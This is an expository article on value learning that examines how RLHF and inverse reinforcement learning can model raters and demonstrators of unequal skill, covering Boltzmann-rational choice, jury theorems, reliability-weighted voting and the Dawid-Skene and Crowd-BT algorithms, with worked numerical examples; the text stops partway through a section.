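# Differences in Rater and Demonstrator Expertise as Information for Value Learning

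## How systems learn objectives from people of unequal skill

Value learning uses people's behaviour or judgements to infer what they want an AI system to pursue, so that nobody has to write out the full objective. The evidence comes from raters (many papers call them annotators, labelers or teachers), who compare or score a system's outputs, and from demonstrators, who are recorded performing a task. People in both groups differ in how well they know the subject and how carefully they work. Researchers disagree about whether a system learns the right objective better by modelling these differences than by treating them as noise.

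In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot answers to three medical cases: a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In the first case, a 35-year-old man has a cough, a runny nose, mild muscle aches and a slight fever, and both chatbots diagnose a common cold. One recommends rest, fluids, steam inhalation, and paracetamol if the fever rises. The other recommends much the same plus five days of antibiotics. A physician who follows clinical guidelines would pick the first answer, because antibiotics do nothing against a cold. Across the three cases, most participants preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines.

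Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot on patients' preferences. The patients' intended objective is presumably a quick and safe recovery, but their choices, taken at face value, reward antibiotics for colds.

### Learning from comparisons and from demonstrations

Developers turn to people because objectives are hard to specify. A system needs a reward function, a formal objective that gives each outcome or action a number, and anyone who writes one by hand for "good medical advice" will leave something out. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which systems exploited such gaps. Value learning assumes that people can recognise or produce good results even when they can't define them, and it treats their choices as evidence about the definition.

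Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of value learning that developers use on chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual steps. Developers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise

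E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the new model π has drifted from the fine-tuned model π_ref. The number τ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, raters scored each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for a prompt. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the method from game playing and robotics in 2017 through text summarisation in 2020 to InstructGPT.

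Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations of behaviour and looks for reward functions that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. If a driver slows down outside every school, a reward function that penalises speed near children is a fair guess, but other reward functions always fit too. For example, one that gives every outcome the same value makes any driving optimal. The inference also depends on the driver's skill, because a learner that takes a clumsy demonstrator for an expert will mistake the clumsiness for part of the goal. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) cites several earlier projects in imitation learning and IRL that estimated the quality of demonstrations to extrapolate to better performance.

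Freedman and colleagues observe that almost all deployed reward learning systems treat raters' feedback as if it all came from one standard person with a fixed error rate.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual description of that standard person is the Boltzmann-rational model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers option i to option j as

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j))))

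R is the reward function, and β, the rationality parameter, is a non-negative number that describes how reliably the rater picks the better option. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. As β grows, the rater comes closer to picking the better option every time. Errors are more likely when the two options are close in value, which makes the formula a plausible description of how people choose.

| Rationality parameter β | Chance of picking the better option, reward gap of 1 | Same, reward gap of 2 |
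|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Statisticians have used a version of this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Setting β to 1 for everyone turns the Boltzmann-rational formula into the Bradley-Terry model, which is the form Liu and colleagues give for fitting reward models. So the standard method assumes that all raters are equally skilled.

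The figure of 73% appears twice in the table, and that is a problem. A rater with β = 1 facing a gap of 1 behaves exactly like a rater with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 2. Rearranging the formula shows why:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(R(i) − R(j))

A researcher can measure the left side by giving one rater enough comparisons, but this determines only the product on the right side, not its factors. Suppose a rater picks the guideline answer 73% of the time, which makes the left side equal to 1. The rater may have a β of 1 and see a gap of 1. Or the rater may be very careful (β = 4) and think the two answers nearly equal (a gap of 0.25), or be very careless (β = 0.25) and strongly prefer the guideline answer (a gap of 4). More comparisons of the same kind from that rater cannot distinguish these cases, so statisticians say that β and the size of R are not separately identifiable. The zero point of R is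 also undetermined because, as Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

With one rater, the arbitrary unit of reward does little harm. The answers rank the same in any unit, although the unit does affect how strongly the reward counteracts the drift penalty in RLHF. The unit matters more with two raters, because their judgments have to be put on one scale. Freedman and colleagues prove that a learner can use choice frequencies to recover each rater's β, a measure of how reliably the rater picks the better answer, up to a factor that depends on the reward gap between the answers. If two raters judge the same pair, this factor is the same for both and cancels when their βs are compared. A rater who picks the better answer 98% of the time then has about eight times the β of one who picks it 62% of the time, whatever the gap is.

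That result holds only if both raters see the same gap in reward between the options. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that raters share one reward function and differ only in reliability. Methods that estimate β and the reward function jointly often rely on the same assumption. Without it, the eightfold difference could equally mean that one rater cares eight times as much.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

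The formula was made for random errors, such as those made when a rater misreads a line, gets tired, or compares two answers of nearly equal quality. These errors should be more common on close comparisons and less common when several people vote. Both patterns appeared in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project. Its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Using the most common verdict of three raters instead of one rater's verdict raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

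Some rater disagreement that looks like random error has other causes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared paid crowd raters with screened experts on the same 10,461 pairs of answers and grouped the pairs by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote them. The expert and crowd verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51% of pairs from widely separated ones. If random slips explained all the disagreement, it should have fallen as the gap between models widened. This is a rough test because the gap is between the models' average quality, and any single pair of answers may be closer or further apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the raters who answered most inconsistently and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, while average ratings moved by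 13 points on a 100-point scale, further than errors that cancel out would move them.

Missing knowledge is a different failure, in which the rater would choose correctly if told one more fact. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong date or name, in one of two long answers and left the style alone. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more accurate answer 77% of the time. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT on questions about medicines, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators almost always agreed on which answer was better, but agreed much less on which answers contained false statements. Beginners flagged 46% of the chatbot's answers, advanced evaluators 33% and experts 56%, so the ability to spot errors did not rise steadily with expertise.

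The Bangalore study came close to testing whether participants lacked knowledge. Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 new participants the guideline answer with a short note added. The note for the cold explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Preferences shifted towards the guideline answer among people with and without degrees, as one would expect if many of the original participants lacked a relevant fact. However, the notes also acknowledged local practice, and this courtesy may have persuaded some people by itself.

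A rater with a consistent bias keeps erring in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar examples: raters see longer answers as more helpful, and they prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Language models used as raters can be biased too. The three that Jha used as judges reversed their verdict on between 24% and 45% of items when the two answers swapped places. Averaging the judgments of many raters does not remove a bias they share.

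No value of β can represent this, because β is never negative and the formula therefore always gives the better option at least an even chance. If most raters choose the antibiotics, a learner that uses the formula must conclude that antibiotics are the better answer. The more consistently the raters choose them, the higher the β it assigns, so it cannot distinguish a firmly held bias from expertise. The learner can't simply defer to doctors either. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of Indian doctors said they prescribed antibiotics for viral infections.

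Finally, raters may have different values and so want different things from an answer, even when they know the same facts and make no mistakes. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and they argue that some of the disagreement reflected differences of professional judgement. When the researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, adding the expert's stated criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts had written those criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations.

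In practice these sources are hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three raters may be consistent, and their disagreement looks like a clash of values, but a clearer instruction might end it. Other raters have no preference and answer because the form requires it.

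### Expertise that depends on the question

So β describes random error well but the other sources of disagreement badly. Giving each rater a single β also ignores how a person's expertise varies by subject. A cardiologist may be an excellent judge of advice on chest pain but only an ordinary judge of advice on rashes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore make β depend on both the comparison and the rater. In their simulations, each rater has a region of competence, and some comparisons fall outside every rater's region, so no rater gives a reliable answer to them.

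Some evidence suggests that real experts behave like this. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to judge research reports, first on questions near their field and then on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. An automated judge matched their overall preferences 65% of the time on the first set and 57% on the second. The samples were small (60 and 75 comparisons), but the same people apparently applied a different standard when they knew the material well.

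Medical data gives less support. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether chatbot answers met set criteria. They found no sign that disagreement changed when physicians judged cases in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

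### How often raters disagree

Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in early RLHF papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported 77% agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic project that had not screened its raters for agreement, reported about 63%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

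The summarisation researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of the same comparisons, slightly less often than the raters agreed with them, so the raters' 23% disagreement with the researchers should not be read as a shortfall in skill. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), did report a gap. When choosing among four options, its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

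If two raters each pick the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each is right about 84% of the time. The calculation fails if the raters share a bias, since two people who always prefer the longer answer will agree perfectly and may both be wrong. When the summarisation researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they had pooled their knowledge or adopted a common habit.

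Experts in later studies have not agreed much more often. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, reports that experts in the same occupation agreed on 71% of comparisons, even though a comparison took over an hour on average. The specialists in the study by Hwang and colleagues agreed 55% of the time, or 83% if cases where only one of them called a tie get half credit. Jha found that two experts judging the same pair disagreed half the time. The physicians in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing chatbots, split on 22.5% of cases. Agreement appears much higher in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with scores above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but its makers had already removed the samples with high disagreement.

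In the HealthBench analysis, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. This figure measures leniency, so it suggests that correcting for strict and generous graders would achieve little, though physicians may still differ in reliability. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. However, 82% of the variation was tied to neither the physician nor the grading criterion and remained unexplained.

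### Five positions and three questions

Researchers disagree about how to handle these differences in skill. Some would pool every rater's answers equally and rely on errors cancelling out across many raters. Others would estimate each rater's reliability and give more weight to the more reliable ones. A third group treats the differences themselves as evidence, because the mistakes that novices make and experts avoid carry information about what both were trying to do. Sceptics deny that behaviour can separate a person's aims from their errors, and an impossibility theorem supports them. Still others hold that raters differ in values as well as skill, in which case weighting by expertise would also implicitly favour the experts' values.

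Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is whether weighting raters by expertise beats a simple average, since the weights must be estimated from the same imperfect answers. The second is what happens when the most expert raters share a bias, as doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds may. The third is whether a system can outperform its best teacher, which would require it to infer what people were aiming for from examples in which nobody fully achieved it.

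## The case for pooling all raters equally

Most developers pool raters by default, fitting a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons. One argument for this is that random errors cancel out over many ratings, while weights based on each rater's reliability take data to estimate and can easily be wrong. Equal weighting is also simple and leaves raters little to manipulate.

### How errors cancel

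The mathematical core of the argument is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right about 65% of the time, that of 11 raters about 75%, and that of 101 raters about 98%.

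This works because the expected lead of the correct option grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number. Among 101 raters, about 61 should vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 vote correctly, which is two standard deviations below the expected count. The raters don't need equal skill. If half are right 62% of the time and half 98%, a large group does at least as well as one in which everyone is right 80% of the time.

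When raters are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 raters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a larger sample of the Bangalore participants who preferred antibiotics for a cold would only have made the wrong verdict more certain. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. Raters who see the same misleading evidence tend to err together. One can treat their errors as independent by looking at each question separately, but then the average rater is probably right less than half the time on the misleading questions. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups comes from unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups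 are more reliable, which is all that pooling needs. The theorem also requires an objectively correct option, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. This assumption may fail if raters want different things.

In the famous demonstration of pooling, visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence each to guess how much meat an ox would yield. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 entries and reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found copying errors in both numbers. The middle guess was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb, and the mean of all the guesses was also 1,197 lb. The match between the mean and the true weight was partly luck, because individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62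 lb. Even if the guesses were independent and unbiased, one would expect their mean to miss by a pound or two.

Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. Galton's ox contest is therefore good evidence for averaging guesses when most of the guessers know the subject, but weaker evidence when most don't.

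### What weights cost

Giving the butchers' guesses more weight might have improved Galton's result, but Wallis points out that a single contest offers no way to calculate the weights, because nobody has a track record. Even with track records, the gain from weighting is less certain than it seems.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two ways of combining several measures, such as exam scores and grades, into one prediction. The first uses regression to find the weights that best fit past data. The second puts all the measures on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

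| What the measures predicted | People | Measures | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Fitted weights outperformed equal weights only in the largest sample. In a small sample, regression fits noise as well as the real pattern, and Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per measure to match equal weights. The psychiatric data, the largest sample, had 78 observations per measure, while the Illinois data had nine.

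Perfect weights also help less than one might expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet the two totals have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for the fact that, near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the result.

The same argument applies to raters if we treat each rater's answers as a predictor of the right answer. By Dawes's rule, estimating regression weights for 50 raters would take 750 to 1,000 questions with known answers, each answered by all 50. A developer can test each rater separately with far fewer questions, but the results are noisy. A rater who gets 15 of 20 test questions right has a measured accuracy of 75% with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true figure could easily be 65% or 85%.

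This defence is weakest for small panels. If one expert who is right 98% of the time votes with two novices who are each right 62% of the time, the majority is right only 85% of the time, because the novices can outvote the expert. Matching the expert alone would take a majority vote among roughly 70 such novices. Equal weighting also requires every measure to point in the right direction, as Dawes's did. A rater who is wrong more often than right doesn't meet that condition.

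Equal votes can also reduce the incentive to vote strategically. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one extra vote break any tie. Under this rule, a rater who wants A to win can do no better than vote for A. With estimated weights, a rater could earn a high weight on easy questions and use it on the ones they care about, or, if the weights reward agreement, copy what they expect others to choose. Equal votes can still be manipulated, since someone who opens five accounts gets five votes.

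### What a pooled fit estimates

Unlike a jury, which only has to pick the better option, a reward model also has to estimate how much better it is. Unequal rater skill distorts this estimate even if every error is random.

In this example pool, half the raters are novices with β = 0.5 and half are experts with β = 4. They share one reward function and judge the same pairs. The last column below gives the reward difference that a model would infer if it assumed a single rater with β = 1, which is ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the pooled choice rate.

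| True reward gap | Novices pick the better item | Experts pick the better item | Pooled rate | Gap the single-rater model infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 95% | over 99.9% | 98% | 3.7 |

Reading a gap of 1 as 1.4 is harmless by itself, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. But the second gap is three times the first, and the model makes it only 1.6 times as large. Neither changing the unit nor adding more data of the same kind corrects that ratio. On very close pairs, the pool behaves like a rater with the average β of 2.25. As the gap widens and the experts become almost always right, the only errors left are the novices', so the inferred gap grows at the novices' slow rate.

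An eightfold difference in β is large but not absurd. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The equivalent of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. However, judging angles is very different from judging medical advice.

Pooling raters can do more than stretch the reward scale. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that some mixtures of Boltzmann raters match no single Boltzmann rater. In the single-rater model, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate comparisons must equal the probability of the reverse cycle. Their example is an equal mix of two raters, one who gives three items rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and one who gives them 1, 2 and 4. The two probabilities differ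 for this mix.

Those raters differ in their rewards, but a difference in skill is enough to break the rule. Let A be worth 3 more than B, and B worth 1 more than C. Under the single-rater model, the pooled choices imply gaps of 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 3.7. The same pool's direct choices between A and C imply a gap of 2.8, while the true gap is 4. No single set of scores can match all three choice rates. The size of the mismatch varies a lot. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, the two steps add up to 2.42 and the direct comparison gives 2.40.

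Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no scores reproduce the real choice rates, fitting yields the scores whose predicted rates are closest to them, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Two developers with the same raters and unlimited data can therefore get different rewards if they sample different pairs.

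In practice the misfit may be modest. Xing also tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and found that no single set of scores could have produced them. But inconsistencies with a single set of scores made up only 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from chance alone. The votes came from many people and covered many prompts, so unequal skill may not be the cause.

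### When the order fails too

The magnitudes in the table are wrong, but there is a general reason why the order is right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks items by Borda count, which here means an item's average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. If raters share a reward function and differ only in β, the better of two items has a higher chance of beating any given rival, whichever rater is judging. The exception is a rater with a β of 0, who adds only noise. With enough data, the pooled ranking is therefore correct, provided all items face the same mix of rivals and raters receive pairs at random.

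A well-meaning developer can easily break the second condition by sending close calls to experts and obvious ones to novices. Suppose the experts pick the better item 98% of the time at a gap of 1, and the novices 82% of the time at a gap of 3. A single-rater model infers gaps of 4 and 1.5 from these rates. Now suppose novices compare answer A with a reference answer, and experts compare answer B with the same reference. A is better than the reference by 3, and B by 1. The model ranks B above A, although A is better by 2, and extra votes only increase its confidence in the wrong ranking.

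Comparing A with B directly would help, but it doesn't always correct the ranking. Xing constructs a case with three answers in which A is best and C is worst, and raters compare each pair equally often. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, yet B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, so the fitted model ranks B first. Xing is describing raters who pay more attention to some pairs than to others, but assigning the best raters to compare B with C would have the same effect.

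A defender of pooling can answer this simply by proposing that raters be assigned to pairs at random. Random assignment uses some expert time on easy questions, but it doesn't require estimating anyone's skill.

### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions depend only on how the options rank. Dawes makes this point about graduate admissions, where a department with a fixed number of places has to find the best applicants but doesn't need to know how much better they are. The same is true of a chatbot that drafts ten answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

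The sizes of the scores, as well as their order, matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose raters have compared partial relief, truly worth 1, and a full cure, worth 3, against no improvement, worth 0. One treatment always brings partial relief. The other either cures the patient or does nothing, so on average it is better if it works more than a third of the time. A system using pooled scores of 1.4 for relief and 2.3 for a cure would choose it only if it worked more than 61% of the time. If it works half the time, the system picks the wrong treatment, even though it ranks all three outcomes correctly.

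Pooling distorts trade-offs in a similar way. If one serious harm has a weight of 3 and two small conveniences have a weight of 1 each, the harm should outweigh the conveniences. After pooling, the conveniences outweigh the harm, 2.8 to 2.3.

RLHF is sensitive to the size of reward gaps. The policy that maximises its training objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With τ = 1, a true gap of 3 between two answers should multiply the odds of the better one by 20, but the pooled estimate multiplies them by 10. A true gap of 1 should multiply them by 2.7, but the pooled estimate multiplies them by 4.1. Training therefore pushes too hard on small differences and too weakly on large ones. A developer can adjust τ to correct either error,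 but no single value corrects both.

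## The case for weighting raters by estimated reliability

Pooling gets the size of reward gaps wrong because it treats a novice's slip and an expert's considered verdict as choices by the same person. Weighting drops that assumption. The case for it can start from an undisputed theorem that equal votes waste information when a developer knows how accurate each rater is. But developers rarely have correct answers to check raters against, so they must estimate accuracy from the votes themselves.

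### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose raters choose between answers A and B, both answers are equally likely to be right at the outset, and the raters err independently. A rater who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for A when A is right as when B is right. By Bayes' rule, each vote for A multiplies the odds on A by that ratio, and each vote for B divides them by it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each vote the weight

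w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and pick the answer with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984.

If one rater who is right 90% of the time prefers A, and three who are each right 60% of the time prefer B, a simple majority chooses B. When votes are weighted by reliability, the first rater's vote counts for 2.20 and the other three count for 0.41 each, or 1.22 together, so A wins by 0.98. That margin is the log odds on A, so A has about a 73% chance of being right.

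Six of the weaker raters would all have to agree to outvote her. On a panel of her and six such raters, a simple majority is right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. She is also right 90% of the time on her own, so the weights here do little more than prevent the other raters from reducing accuracy. The weaker raters add much only in larger numbers.

The formula gives a weight of zero to a rater who guesses at random and a weight of −0.41 to one who is right 40% of the time, so a vote for A from the second rater is evidence for B. In the jury theorem, adding raters like the second makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If their accuracy is known, though, they are as useful as raters who are right 60% of the time.

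For Boltzmann-rational raters, the best weights on any given pair are proportional to the raters' βs, because the log odds that a rater picks the better item are β times the reward gap. An expert with a β of 4 counts for as much as eight novices with a β of 0.5, whether the choice is close or obvious. With enough data, a reward model that uses each rater's own β, instead of setting them all to 1, also recovers the right proportions between reward gaps.

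In practice accuracy is never known exactly, and the weights magnify the uncertainty. A rater who answers 15 of 20 test questions correctly gets a weight of 1.10, but accuracies one standard error lower or higher would give 0.62 or 1.73. A rater who answers all 20 correctly gets an infinite weight and outweighs everyone else combined. A common precaution is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record, which reduces that infinite weight to 3.04. Some forecasting panels similarly weight experts by test scores.

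### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Raters' accuracy can be estimated from their votes alone, because how often raters agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose each vote is scored +1 for A and −1 for B, and each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right. If two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ err independently, the average product of their votes is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three raters give three such products, with three unknown accuracies.

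For example, raters who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time agree with one another on 74%, 58% and 56% of questions. If their answers are coded as +1 or −1, the average products for each pair are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve the first rater and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2p₁ − 1)², where p₁ is the first rater's accuracy. Taking the positive square root makes p₁ 90%, without using any known right answers. The negative root would make it 10%. The calculation depends heavily on raters making errors independently, because it counts any error they share as accuracy.

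Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a version of this idea for larger crowds. They tabulate how each rater's votes vary with every other rater's, then weight the raters by the table's leading eigenvector, which is roughly the set of numbers, one per rater, whose pairwise products best reproduce the table. They tested this on simulated raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, who judged the movements of a simulated walking robot. In 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, the weighted vote beat the majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage grew as the raters' error rates spread further apart. The method needs every rater to judge every pair, which few developers would pay for.

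### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

When raters judge different items, the classic tool is an algorithm that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden answers and estimating the quantities that depend on them. Here is a simplified run with five raters and four questions.

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
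|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

The algorithm starts by treating vote shares as probabilities. On each of the first three questions, the majority answer gets 80%. On the fourth, B gets 60% and A gets 40%.

It then estimates each rater's accuracy as the average probability of the answers the rater chose. Rater 1 chose answers with probabilities of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40%, for an average of 70%. Rater 3 chose answers with probabilities of 20%, 80%, 80% and 60%, for an average of 60%. Raters 4 and 5 also average 60%, because each disagreed with the majority once.

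Next, the algorithm converts these accuracies into log-odds weights and counts the votes again. Raters 1 and 2 each get a weight of 0.85, and the other three each get 0.41. On question 4, A totals 1.69 and B totals 1.22, so the probability of A rises to 62%, reversing the majority verdict. The new probabilities give new accuracies, and the cycle repeats until the estimates converge.

| Round | Accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | Accuracy of raters 3, 4 and 5 | Probability of A on question 4 |
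|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 52% | 99.7% |

The algorithm's estimates point in a sensible direction but are too confident. It gives raters 1 and 2 near-perfect scores because they agreed with each other on all four questions. Two people answering by coin flip would do that only one time in 16, but five raters make ten pairs, so about half of all groups of five coin-flippers would contain at least one such pair. The algorithm needs far more than four questions to produce estimates that can be trusted.

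The original algorithm describes each rater by a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single accuracy. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write out its two steps for comparisons that can end in a win for either answer or a tie. Let C_j(t, k) be the chance that rater j reports verdict k when the true verdict is t, and let π(t) be how common verdict t is overall. The first step is

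P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × the product, over all raters j who judged the item, of C_j(t, verdict of j)

The second step re-estimates C_j(t, k) as the share of items on which rater j said k, weighting each item by the current probability that its true verdict is t. It also sets π(t) to the average of those probabilities. Each round improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

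The confusion matrix allows for a bias peculiar to one rater. Suppose a rater votes for antibiotics 95% of the time when a patient needs them and 70% of the time when the patient doesn't. This rater's vote for antibiotics has a weight of 0.31, but a vote against them has a weight of 1.79 because it is unusual. The algorithm can learn this bias only if enough of the other raters don't share it.

### Difficult items and paired comparisons

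Dawid and Skene's model ignores the difficulty of the question. GLAD (the Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties), which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds it. As Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, set it out, a rater with ability a is right about an item of easiness e with probability

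P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × e))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with ability in place of β and easiness in place of the reward gap. GLAD also alternates between two steps. It computes the probability of each answer from the current ability and easiness values, then searches for the values that best fit those probabilities.

One of the simulated crowds in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues shows why weights should account for task difficulty. The crowd faces 500 easy tasks, which everybody gets right, and 250 hard ones, on which 8 good workers are right 95% of the time and 16 bad workers 54% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, a good worker is right 98% of the time and a bad one 85%. Weights based on those averages would let three bad workers outvote a good one. But workers disagree only on the hard tasks, and there a single good worker should outweigh all 16 bad ones together.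 Zhao and colleagues also use their reliability estimates to choose which worker to ask next.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, brings reliability into paired comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula for the chance that a rater prefers item i to item j:

P(i preferred to j) = η σ(R(i) − R(j)) + (1 − η) σ(R(j) − R(i))

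Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and η is the rater's reliability. A rater with an η of 1 follows the usual Bradley-Terry model, one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with an η of 0 follows the same model with the sign of every reward reversed.

Crowd-BT suits raters who occasionally click without reading, while the Boltzmann-rational model suits raters who read everything but judge imprecisely. In Crowd-BT, a rater with an η of 0.9 errs at least 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. A Boltzmann-rational rater with a positive β almost never errs when the gap in reward between the options is wide enough. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT needs anchor items to set its starting values for reliability.

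### Why βs and rewards can be estimated together

With one rater, β and the size of the reward gaps can't be separated. If several raters share a reward function, their βs can be compared, and so can the reward gaps. The table below gives the log odds that each of three such raters chooses the better item in each of three pairs. Each entry is the rater's β times the pair's reward gap.

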